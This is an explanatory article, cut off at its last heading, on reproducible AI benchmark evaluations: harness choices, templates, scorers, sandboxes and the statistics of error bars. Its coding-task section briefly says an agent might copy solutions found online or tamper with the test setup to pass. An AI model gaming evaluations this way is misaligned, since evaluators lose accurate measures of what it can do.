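# Making AI evaluations reproducible: harnesses, containers, prompts, scorers and error bars

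## What an evaluation harness does and which of its choices can change a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use it to measure what an AI model can do. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release models, and other people use those scores to compare models, decide whether one is fit for some purpose, or judge whether it needs regulating. The evaluation harness is the software that produces the score. It loads each item, queries the model, scores the output and records the result.

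*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) examines 57 harnesses and distinguishes the benchmark, which supplies the tasks, data, reference answers and metric, from the harness, which carries out the measurement. It finds the same five stages of work across the 57: installing the software and its credentials, specifying the model, data and scorer, executing, assessing the outputs, and reporting. Evaluators make choices at every stage. Together, these choices, from the model version and prompt to the scorer, are called the configuration, and a run is one pass over the whole benchmark under one configuration. Papers usually name the model and the benchmark but give only part of the configuration, so two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ even if nobody made a mistake.

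The word "harness" is ambiguous. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces it from horse tack to the "test harness" of software engineering, then to the evaluation harness, and most recently to the "agent harness". The agent harness, also known by the older name "scaffold", is the software around a model that lets it act (its tools, the loop of steps, memory handling and stopping rules). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both "evaluation harness" and "scaffold", and treats the scaffold as part of what the evaluation harness tests. Several 2026 papers use "harness" alone to mean the scaffold. Below, "harness" means the evaluation harness unless stated otherwise.

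### A multiple-choice question

Take an invented item: "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?", with the options oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon.

The harness first loads the item from a data file, after the evaluator has chosen a release of the dataset, a subset, and an order for the options. The documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a widely used harness, includes an example that shuffles the options with a fixed random seed, so that every run has the same order, and updates the correct letter to match. Without the seed, a model that favours option A would gain or lose marks by luck. Irregular data can also change a score. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that every question in ARC, a set of school science questions, has four options except one, which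 has five. A harness that handled only the letters A to D would omit the fifth option, which might be the right one.

Next the harness inserts the item into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every item. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that four public code libraries each use a different template for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. EleutherAI's template ends with a prompt to think step by step. One OpenAI template includes instructions to reason and to end with a line in a set form, another calls only for the letter, and the company Groq's specifies the form of the last line but doesn't mention reasoning. Some of the libraries also add a system message, an instruction placed before the question. A model that would get the photosynthesis question wrong if it answered immediately may get it right when the template includes an instruction to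 reason first.

To query the model, the evaluator sets a temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The defaults in the same four libraries run from 0 to 1. At a high temperature, a model that is nearly undecided between oxygen and carbon dioxide can change its answer from one run to the next. The evaluator also picks a provider, the company whose computers run the model. Epoch AI found that some providers cut responses off below their advertised length limit, and a response that stops mid-reasoning contains no answer letter to score. Other requests fail because the provider is busy, and the harness can retry them or count them as wrong. When Epoch AI compared providers, it counted a request as wrong after three failed retries, but for the scores on its public hub it normally makes sure that no errors remain.

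The scorer is the rule or program that turns an output into a mark. It has to find the answer in the text, and most harnesses do this by searching for a pattern. If the pattern matches only "Answer: C" and the model writes "It is carbon dioxide, option C", a correct answer gets no credit.

Harnesses can also avoid written answers altogether. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The harness can therefore compute how probable each option is as a continuation of the question, and take the most probable one as the model's choice. For a question x and an option y with tokens y₀, y₁ and so on, the quantity is

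log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁)

or in words, the sum of the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, each given everything before it. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so every extra token can only lower the sum, and long options start at a disadvantage. Suppose "oxygen" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, "carbon dioxide" is two tokens with −2.3 and −0.1, and the other options are far behind. The sums are −2.0 and −2.4, so the model's choice is oxygen, and the mark is zero. Now divide each sum by the number of tokens. Oxygen stays at −2.0, carbon dioxide moves to −1.2, and the same model with the same probabilities is right. Biderman and colleagues describe this correction and two others: dividing by length in bytes, which does not depend on how a particular model splits words, and subtracting the log-probability the option has when the question is absent. Papers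 often leave out which one they used. Many commercial models do not expose the probabilities at all, and evaluators then have to fall back on written answers.

After marking the answers, the harness averages the marks, and the score depends on how it does this. Suppose a benchmark has 100 history questions and 10 law questions, and a model gets 90 and 5 of them right. Averaging over questions gives 95 out of 110, or 86%, while averaging the two subject scores, 90% and 50%, gives 70%. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, can be averaged either way; its official script averages over questions. If the harness runs several trials, meaning several attempts by the model at the same item, the usual summary is pass@1, the chance that a single trial succeeds, averaged over items. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and it rises as k grows. Some harnesses also report a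 standard error, the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimated score and the true value. From it they can compute a confidence interval, a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%.

Last, the harness writes a log, the stored record of the run. The log doesn't affect the original mark, but it can let an evaluator correct that mark later. If the log holds the model's full output, an evaluator who discovers that the scorer's pattern missed "option C" can fix the scorer and mark the saved answer again. If the log holds only the marks, the evaluator has to pay for another query.

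### A coding task

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in popular Python projects. Each item consists of the report, a copy of the project's code, and a set of tests. Loading and the prompt template work much as before, but the template must also describe the job. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. A task told the agent to write a script but didn't say where to save it, and the tests checked only one location, so a working script saved elsewhere failed.

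The larger difference lies in the query, because the model does not answer once. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the results, and the scaffold manages all of this. *MedicalHarness* (2026), one of the papers that call the scaffold a harness, defines it as three procedures, C, U and T. At step t there is a state sₜ, which contains the history so far, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. The scaffold and the model then repeat the following, where "~" means "drawn at random from":

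- cₜ = C(sₜ): the scaffold builds the context, the text the model will see;
- aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ): the model, whose response distribution is π, produces an action;
- (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x): the scaffold carries out the action on task x, collects the observation oₜ and updates the state.

The loop ends when the stopping rule T returns 1 for the state. Under this definition, an agent is a model together with its scaffold, so a score on an agent benchmark measures the combination.

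Each procedure can raise or lower the score. If C trims old messages to save space and one of them held the name of the faulty file, the model may edit the wrong file. If U rejects edits that are not in an exact format, a model trained on a different format spends its steps on failed edits. T may stop a slow but sound repair one message before it is finished. An example agent in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation has a limit of 30 messages and three attempts at submitting an answer. Because the model may try again after a wrong submission, its success rate is higher than it would be with one submission, and the two rates measure different things.

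*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which also uses "harness" to mean the scaffold, notes that published scores identify the model but omit most of these decisions. Readers then treat the score as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress, or a forecast of how a deployed agent will perform, though one number cannot safely serve all three purposes.

Evaluators run a model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without affecting other systems. The most common kind is a container, a packaged set of files and programs that runs in isolation on a shared operating system. The evaluator chooses what goes into the container, how much memory and time it gets, and whether it can reach the internet. Epoch AI warns that an agent with internet access may find the original dataset, or a site that reproduces part of the problem, and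 copy the solution. If a necessary library is missing from the container, the task may be impossible.

The harness scores the repair by running the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. Where the tests run can also change the score. *AgentCompass* (2026), a harness for agent evaluations, can run them in the workspace the agent leaves behind or in a fresh environment, to which it applies only the agent's changes to the code. If the repair depends on a package the agent installed while working, the tests pass in the old workspace and fail in the fresh one. An agent that tampered with the test setup could likewise pass in the old workspace and fail in the fresh one.

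The average score also depends on which problems are counted. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of a benchmark's 500 problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Dropping the other 23 gives a different average from counting them as failures or running them. The log of an agent trial has to record tool calls and their results as well as text, or nobody can later tell whether a failure came from a weak repair or a broken container.

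### The Key Problem

Many of these scoring difficulties arise because the same answer can take many forms. Biderman and colleagues, the developers of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, call this the Key Problem. "Carbon dioxide", "CO₂" and "the gas that people breathe out" are all acceptable answers to the photosynthesis question, and no simple program accepts every such variant and rejects everything else. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what the evaluation is supposed to test.

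Evaluators have three ways of coping, and Biderman and colleagues stress that none is correct in general. One is to restrict the answers so that a program can check them. Multiple choice does this, as does forcing the output into a set format or comparing it with a reference string. The drawback is that picking an answer from a list is a different task from producing one, and Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that the two kinds of test do not agree even on the same questions. Running code against tests also belongs here, though few fields have such a check. Tests have the considerable advantage of accepting any program that behaves correctly, however it is written, but the Terminal-Bench script shows that they can also require details the task never mentioned.

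Evaluators can also let software estimate how close an answer is to a reference. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that two texts share. They take little compute and are in principle repeatable, but they give good paraphrases low scores. Increasingly, the scorer is a language model, known as an LLM judge. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation uses one for mathematics, where "2x+3" and "3+2x" are the same answer but different strings. A judge makes its own errors, and the choice of judge becomes part of the configuration. In Inspect's standard model-graded scorer, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another model, so comparing two models under that default means using a different judge for each.

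Human experts remain. They are slow and expensive, and they too make biased judgements, particularly about whether a complicated answer is factually correct.

### Repeating, comparing and measuring

People who ask for "reproducible" evaluations may want repeatability, comparability or validity. An evaluation is repeatable if running the same configuration again gives the same result, apart from chance variation. Scores are comparable if differences between them come from the models and not the configurations. A score is valid if it reflects the ability the evaluator set out to measure. A harness can provide repeatability without the other two. For example, two laboratories may each have a perfectly repeatable test, but their scores shouldn't be compared if their templates differ.

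Biderman and colleagues describe a repeatable test from their own work that measured the wrong thing. They gave GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model from EleutherAI, the easier ARC questions in two formats. The model did well when the harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, but scored about as well as guessing when the prompt listed lettered options and the harness looked for the letter. The questions were the same, so a lack of scientific knowledge cannot explain the difference. The researchers looked through outputs on similar tests and found that the model was failing to follow the lettered format. Anyone who reran the lettered test with the same settings would have got the same low score, but it would still have been a poor measure of the model's knowledge of science. Biderman and colleagues add that if the lettered format had been the custom when they built the model,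 they might well have decided that their training data was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

A scorer can also fail an agent for doing something better than the scorer allows for. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected solution. Anthropic reports that the model failed the item as written, and an unchanged scorer would fail the same solution every time.

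Comparability and validity can also conflict. Treating all models alike is the surest way to compare them, but a prompt or scaffold that suits one may handicap another. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, gave 30 models the same prompts and warned that a model which did poorly under those conditions might do well under others. The alternative is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring the score closer to the best the model can do. But the evaluator may tune the setup to the test, or put more effort into one model than another. Epoch AI recommends choosing the setup according to the purpose of the evaluation. A standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, while estimating the best current ability requires the leading commercial agent products. That seems right, provided that whoever publishes the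 score says which purpose it was meant for.

### Where the shared harnesses came from

Each research team originally wrote its own evaluation scripts. The research group EleutherAI was among the first to offer a common alternative for language models, called lm-evaluation-harness. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the harness's repository to August 2020, and *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper about the group's work, lists a first version from 2021. The harness standardised how a task defines its data source, its prompt, the requests sent to the model and the calculation of the score, so an evaluator can report a task name and software version instead of a long list of settings. By design, it does not prescribe which benchmarks matter. Where practice varies, Biderman and colleagues first follow whatever procedure the people who train models agree on, partly because those people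 are hard to persuade otherwise. The project is still active, and Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues published version 0.4.12 in May 2026 (*EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, 2026).

In 2022 Stanford's HELM, the project behind *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, also standardised the selection of benchmarks. Liang and colleagues defined a set of core scenarios, a common way of prompting, and seven kinds of metric, including accuracy. Their work raised the share of core scenarios on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96%. Before it, some prominent models had no scenario in common. They also released all the raw prompts and outputs. HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and the original MMLU code still went on to produce different MMLU scores, so a shared harness did not settle how to run a given benchmark. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding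 features and leaderboard results on June 1, 2026. Its maintainers warn that parts of it may stop working as outside providers change their interfaces or withdraw models, a risk for any evaluation that depends on a hosted model.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released Inspect in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presented it as a way towards a consistent approach to safety testing around the world. Inspect standardised the parts of an evaluation: a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answer, and a scorer. The solver may be a single query or a whole agent in a sandbox, so the photosynthesis question and the coding task fit the same structure. The institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, and the package includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Epoch AI runs its own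 evaluations in Inspect and publishes the task definitions along with settings such as the temperature and the system prompt.

Newer harnesses are mostly designed to make their parts easier to swap. Ai2's *olmo-eval*, which the research institute released in June 2026, grew out of OLMES, its 2024 standard for fixing prompt formats and similar details. It is meant for developers who test a model repeatedly during training. A "task" defines what to measure, and a separate "harness" (a third sense of the word, covering the provider, tools, scaffold and sandbox) defines how to run it, so a developer can run the same task on a bare model and then on an agent with a search tool. By default, olmo-eval runs simple question-and-answer benchmarks without a container, because containers add overhead. Harbor, an open framework for agent benchmarks, runs everything in containers. Android Developers' *Changelog*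 (2026) records that Android Bench, Google's benchmark for Android programming, moved to Harbor in July.

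## The statistics of a benchmark score

Suppose model A answers 350 of a benchmark's 500 items correctly and model B answers 365 of the same 500. Their scores, 70% and 73%, are an exact record of that run, but people choosing between the models want to know whether B would still be ahead if both tried again, or if the benchmark had contained other questions. For that purpose the scores are estimates, and their errors depend on whether they estimate performance on the same questions or on a wider set of possible questions.

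### Two kinds of accuracy

A's 70% could estimate how often A would succeed on these 500 items over many repeated attempts, or how often it would succeed on the wider class of items that these 500 represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 800-3 in February 2026).

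For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so chance enters only through the model's answers. If A always gave the same answer to the same question, one run would give its exact benchmark accuracy. Generalised accuracy also depends on which items the benchmark happens to contain, since another 500 might be a little easier or harder. People who cite a score as evidence of ability usually mean generalised accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives some exceptions where the particular items are what matters, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a set of important open problems.

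*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) estimates the error in generalised accuracy by treating the items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. People who build real benchmarks instead collect the questions they can find or write, and discard some. It is therefore safer to read generalised accuracy as accuracy on the questions the same people would have produced if they had built the benchmark again. Those questions may cover a narrower range than "mathematics" or "programming".

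### The standard error

Let p be the probability that A gets a randomly drawn item right, and give each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. The average mark is then p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance of a single mark (its average squared distance from the mean) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the draws are independent, their variances add up, and the total over n items has variance np(1 − p). The score is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

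SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator uses the observed score instead. For A this gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent marks approximately follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. A's 95% confidence interval is therefore 70 ± 4.0, from 66.0% to 74.0%, and B's is 73 ± 3.9. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

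The variance shortcut p(1 − p) works only when every item is scored 0 or 1. With partial credit, the evaluator has to compute the variance from the item scores. Miller notes that Meta used the shortcut for fractional scores too in its Llama 3 report, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide. Miller also suggests reporting the number of items and the standard error beside each published benchmark score.

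### Related items

The derivation assumed independent draws, and many benchmarks break that assumption. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

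Here s_ic is the mark on item i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall score. The sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster, and a pair increases the sum when both marks are above s̄ or both are below it. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the model always gets a cluster entirely right or entirely wrong, the cluster counts as one observation.

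Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, a reading test with 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages, it rose only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51.

When all clusters have the same size m, a simpler rule gives nearly the same result. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, where ρ is the correlation between marks in the same cluster. If A's 500 items were five questions on each of 100 passages, with ρ = 0.3, the factor would be 2.2 and A's interval would widen from ±4.0 to ±6.0 points. The 500 items would give about as much precision as 227 independent ones.

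Real values of ρ vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated ρ at about 0.74 for a small model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template, but only about 0.04 for tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified. Because ρ is so high on GSM-Symbolic, a score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target only 51% of the time.

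Clustered methods need a fair number of clusters, because they estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample. Qiu tried the equivalent method of resampling whole clusters. The resulting intervals contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from a single repository, because one cluster gives no between-cluster variation to estimate. For pass@1, taking ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples. A small subset of a benchmark should therefore be spread over as many sources as possible.

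### Several trials per item

A model's mark on an item can be wrong by luck. Write x for A's chance of success on a given item and σ² for the variance of its mark on that item from one trial to the next. The total variance of a mark is then the sum of Var(x), which reflects differences in difficulty between items, and E[σ²], the average inconsistency within items. If the evaluator runs K trials per item and averages them, the standard error becomes

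SE = √((Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n)

Extra trials reduce the variance from inconsistent answers but not the variance from differences in difficulty between items. Miller gives an example where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two trials per item cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

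Suppose that for model A, inconsistency accounts for 0.07 of the variance of 0.21 and difficulty for the other 0.14. Four trials per item narrow its interval from ±4.0 to ±3.5 points, and infinitely many would only narrow it to ±3.3. The 2,000 marks from four trials form 500 clusters of four, and a common mistake is to treat them as 2,000 independent items, which gives ±2.0.

For benchmark accuracy, the 0.14 drops out, and the interval is ±2.3 points with one trial per item and ±1.2 with four. Evaluators who rerun a benchmark and report the spread between runs are measuring this smaller error. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench because they leave out the error from sampling one set of items rather than another.

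If the answer is a single token and the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can also remove E[σ²] by using the probability of the right token as the mark. Miller advises against removing inconsistency by setting the temperature to zero. Take a true-or-false test on which x is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always passes an item that it used to pass 60% of the time and always fails one that it used to pass 40% of the time. This removes the inconsistency but triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the previous total variance, and more trials can no longer reduce it. The expected score can also change. If x ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1, it rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

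### The gap between A and B

If A and B had taken separate tests, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of B's lead would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.9 points. The 95% interval for B's lead would be 3 ± 5.6, from −2.6 to +8.6.

But A and B answered the same items, and models tend to find the same items hard. The paired standard error takes this into account:

SE_gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

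where r is the correlation between A's marks and B's. If r = 0.6, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval narrows to 3 ± 3.5, from −0.5 to +6.5. In terms of counts, a correlation of about 0.6 means that both models are right on 317 items and both are wrong on 102. They differ on only 81, of which B gets 48 and A gets 33. The other 419 items have no bearing on which model is better, though in the unpaired calculation their difficulty counts as noise. Even so, a split of 48 to 33 is not quite lopsided enough to rule out chance.

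Pairing results by item requires no extra computing, and there seems little reason to omit it when item-level scores are available. It can't be done from two percentages in a published table.

The correlation of 0.6 is invented, but it is close to what Wang found when he compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap between two models of similar accuracy is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This implies a correlation of about 0.5, which would give an interval of ±4.0 for A and B. Leaderboard readers can use this rule when they have no item-level data. Wang derived it from benchmarks that score correctness, and it may not hold for others.

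Pairing also makes repeated trials far more useful. It cancels most of the variance due to difficulty, leaving mainly inconsistency, which averaging can reduce. If inconsistency also accounts for a third of B's variance, four trials per item would narrow the interval on the gap from ±3.5 to ±2.2 points, and a 3-point lead would clearly exceed chance. Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison with one trial per item can establish only differences of at least about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this minimum to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

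### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. If B's true lead is 3 points, a paired comparison on 500 items with one trial each has a power of only about 38%, so it will usually miss the lead. Miller's formula gives the number of items needed:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

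The gap to be detected is δ. For a false-positive rate of 5%, z_{α/2} is 1.96, and for a power of 80%, z_β is 0.84. ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' chances of success, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average inconsistencies of A and B, each divided by that model's number of trials. With one trial each, the middle bracket is the variance of the paired difference in marks, which is 0.163 for A and B. Detecting a gap of 0.03 therefore takes 7.85 × 0.163/0.03², or about 1,420 items. Without pairing, it would take about 3,550.

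The formula can also give the smallest lead detectable with a given number of items. At 80% power, that lead is 5.1 points for the 500 items and 8 points for a benchmark of 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond. With four trials per item, about 530 items would be enough to detect the 3-point gap. That is about 2,100 trials per model, compared with 1,420 when each trial uses a new item, so repetition makes sense mainly when new items are expensive to write.

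In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 items, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example mistakenly sets ω² to 1/9. Two variances of 1/12 with a correlation of 0.5 give an ω² of 1/12, which requires only about 730 items. The advice still holds, because the example also assumes that the models are perfectly consistent, and ordinary right-or-wrong marks are much noisier than that.

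### Small benchmarks

Many recent benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 items because difficult tasks with reliable answers take a lot of work to make. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), breaks down on such tests and usually makes the error bars too small. The problem arises because the standard error is calculated from the observed score. If a model gets everything right, p(1 − p) = 0 and the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from the 2025 AIME II, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, along with others that extended past 100%.

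They recommend two replacements for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed score p̂ would lie within z standard errors, with the standard error computed from p itself and not from p̂. Solving for p gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± (z/2n) × √(4n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²) ) / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed about p beforehand. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely under the prior, then after S right answers out of n the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is its central 95%. The interval also has a different meaning, since p lies inside it with 95% probability, given the prior.

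On a test of 30 items, the three methods give these 95% intervals:

| Right answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (70%) | 53.6% to 86.4% | 52.1% to 83.3% | 52.0% to 83.3% |
| 29 (97%) | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 83.3% to 99.2% |
| 30 (100%) | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals are almost the same, and both make sense near the ceiling. At 70%, the normal approximation does little harm.

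Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 items. Even at 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it uses as its prior. But when Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) independently reached a similar conclusion. With 30 right-or-wrong items, the normal approximation covered the true value 80% of the time, the Wilson interval 96%, and a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior 95%. Those simulations included many extreme success rates. On samples from real benchmark results,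 the normal approximation covered the true value 91% of the time, which is better but still too low.

For model A's 500 items, the Wilson interval is 65.8% to 73.9%, almost the same as before. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of items above which the normal approximation is safe, and argue that evaluators should use the better methods at every sample size. This seems right for single scores on independent items, since the better methods take only one line of code.

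The choice of method is less settled for paired comparisons and clustered items. Bowyer and colleagues also propose a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, but Arawjo found that it performs worse beyond about 125 items and that an older adjusted interval by Bonett and Price has better worst-case coverage, 92% against 89%. With clustered items, only the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues had the right coverage in their simulations, but they generated the data from the same statistical model that the method assumes. For small benchmarks, both papers warn against the popular bootstrap method, which builds an interval by resampling the observed marks.

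### The mixed model in NIST AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues propose to analyse all the marks from a benchmark together, with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). In its simplest form for a benchmark, where p_ij is the chance that AI model i gets item j right, a GLMM looks like this:

log( p_ij/(1 − p_ij) ) = α + β_i + u_j, with u_j ~ N(0, τ²)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. On the right, α is a baseline, β_i is the ability of model i relative to it, and u_j is how easy item j is. Statisticians call β_i a fixed effect because the evaluator cares about these particular models. They call u_j a random effect because the items are a sample from a larger population, with a spread of τ. "Mixed" means that the equation includes both fixed and random effects.

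A model with α + β_i = 1 has a 27%, 73% and 95% chance of success on three items with u_j of −2, 0 and 2. The average is 65%, which is lower than the 73% chance on the middle item, so the evaluator has to average over the whole distribution of item difficulty to get from the fitted GLMM to generalised accuracy.

Random effects can also account for clusters. *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, a 2026 paper on the environmental impact of AI research, used a GLMM to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers. It gave each of the 200 papers its own random effect to account for anything that made all the questions about that paper easier or harder.

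Keller and colleagues fitted GLMMs to results from 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the resulting intervals with those from simpler methods on GPQA Diamond. For generalised accuracy, the plain calculation, the standard deviation over √n, gave the widest intervals. A method that made proper use of several trials per item gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest, while the estimates themselves hardly differed. For benchmark accuracy, the plain calculation gave intervals that were much too wide, for the same reason that A's ±4.0 was too wide above. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a reader told only that one model is "significantly better" cannot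 tell whether the lead would extend to new questions.

A GLMM also separates difficulty from inconsistency, which a single percentage does not. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, their results varied more from question to question but were more consistent across repeated trials of the same question. More trials per item would therefore help more on the logic task. The estimates of difficulty can also expose odd items. In GPQA Diamond, the difficulty question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for the models.

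The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the simple form above, the analyst assumes that the items are independent draws, that u_j follows a bell curve, that trials on the same item are independent, and that a more able model gains the same amount of log-odds on every item. If A is strong in chemistry and B in physics, the last assumption is false and the GLMM needs more terms. NIST notes that GLMMs require more assumptions than the simpler methods but offer some ways to check them. With very few items, there is little data for these checks, and Arawjo says that GLMMs are hard to fit to small samples. A GLMM looks most useful to an organisation that tests many models on the same few hundred items. For one comparison of A and B, the paired formula is adequate and much easier to explain.

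### Errors outside the interval

Every interval so far measures the variation expected from drawing new items or running new trials under the same configuration. It does not include the variation from using another prompt or scaffold, or account for an error that affects every repetition in the same way.

Suppose the scorer rejects one in twenty of B's correct answers because of their format. B's real accuracy is then 76.8%, though its score is 73%. With 500 items, the interval is 69.1% to 76.9%, which barely contains the real accuracy. With 5,000 items, the interval would narrow to 71.8% to 74.2% and exclude the real accuracy, because adding items doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

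LLM judges can produce errors of this kind. The AI Security Institute cites studies in which judges gave higher grades to longer outputs and to models from their own family, and it distinguishes these biases from random noise. A judge can be biased even when it agrees closely with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations of significance tests on biased judges' raw five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". One remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the outputs, estimate the judge's bias from that sample, and correct the scores and their intervals. Further judging by the same model cannot provide the new information about the scorer that this correction requires.

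A poor prompt causes a similar error. GPT-NeoX-20B scored about as well as guessing on the lettered version of the ARC questions, and adding more questions in that format would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting the score.

Leaked answers are slightly different, because the score still correctly records performance on the benchmark. Suppose A scores 70% on the 500 items, but 50 of them were in its training data and it got all 50 right from memory. It got 300 of the other 450 right, or 66.7%, which is a better guide to how it will do on questions it has never seen.

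## Repeated runs of the same evaluation

An evaluator who reruns a benchmark under an unchanged configuration will usually get a slightly different score. The main cause is the way language models pick their words. At each step the model gives every token a number, zᵢ, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with z of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, its probability approaches 100%, and when T is set to 0 the software takes the token with the largest z. In practice, scores still vary at temperature 0, although many evaluators have used it because it should remove the randomness.

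### Why answers vary at temperature 0

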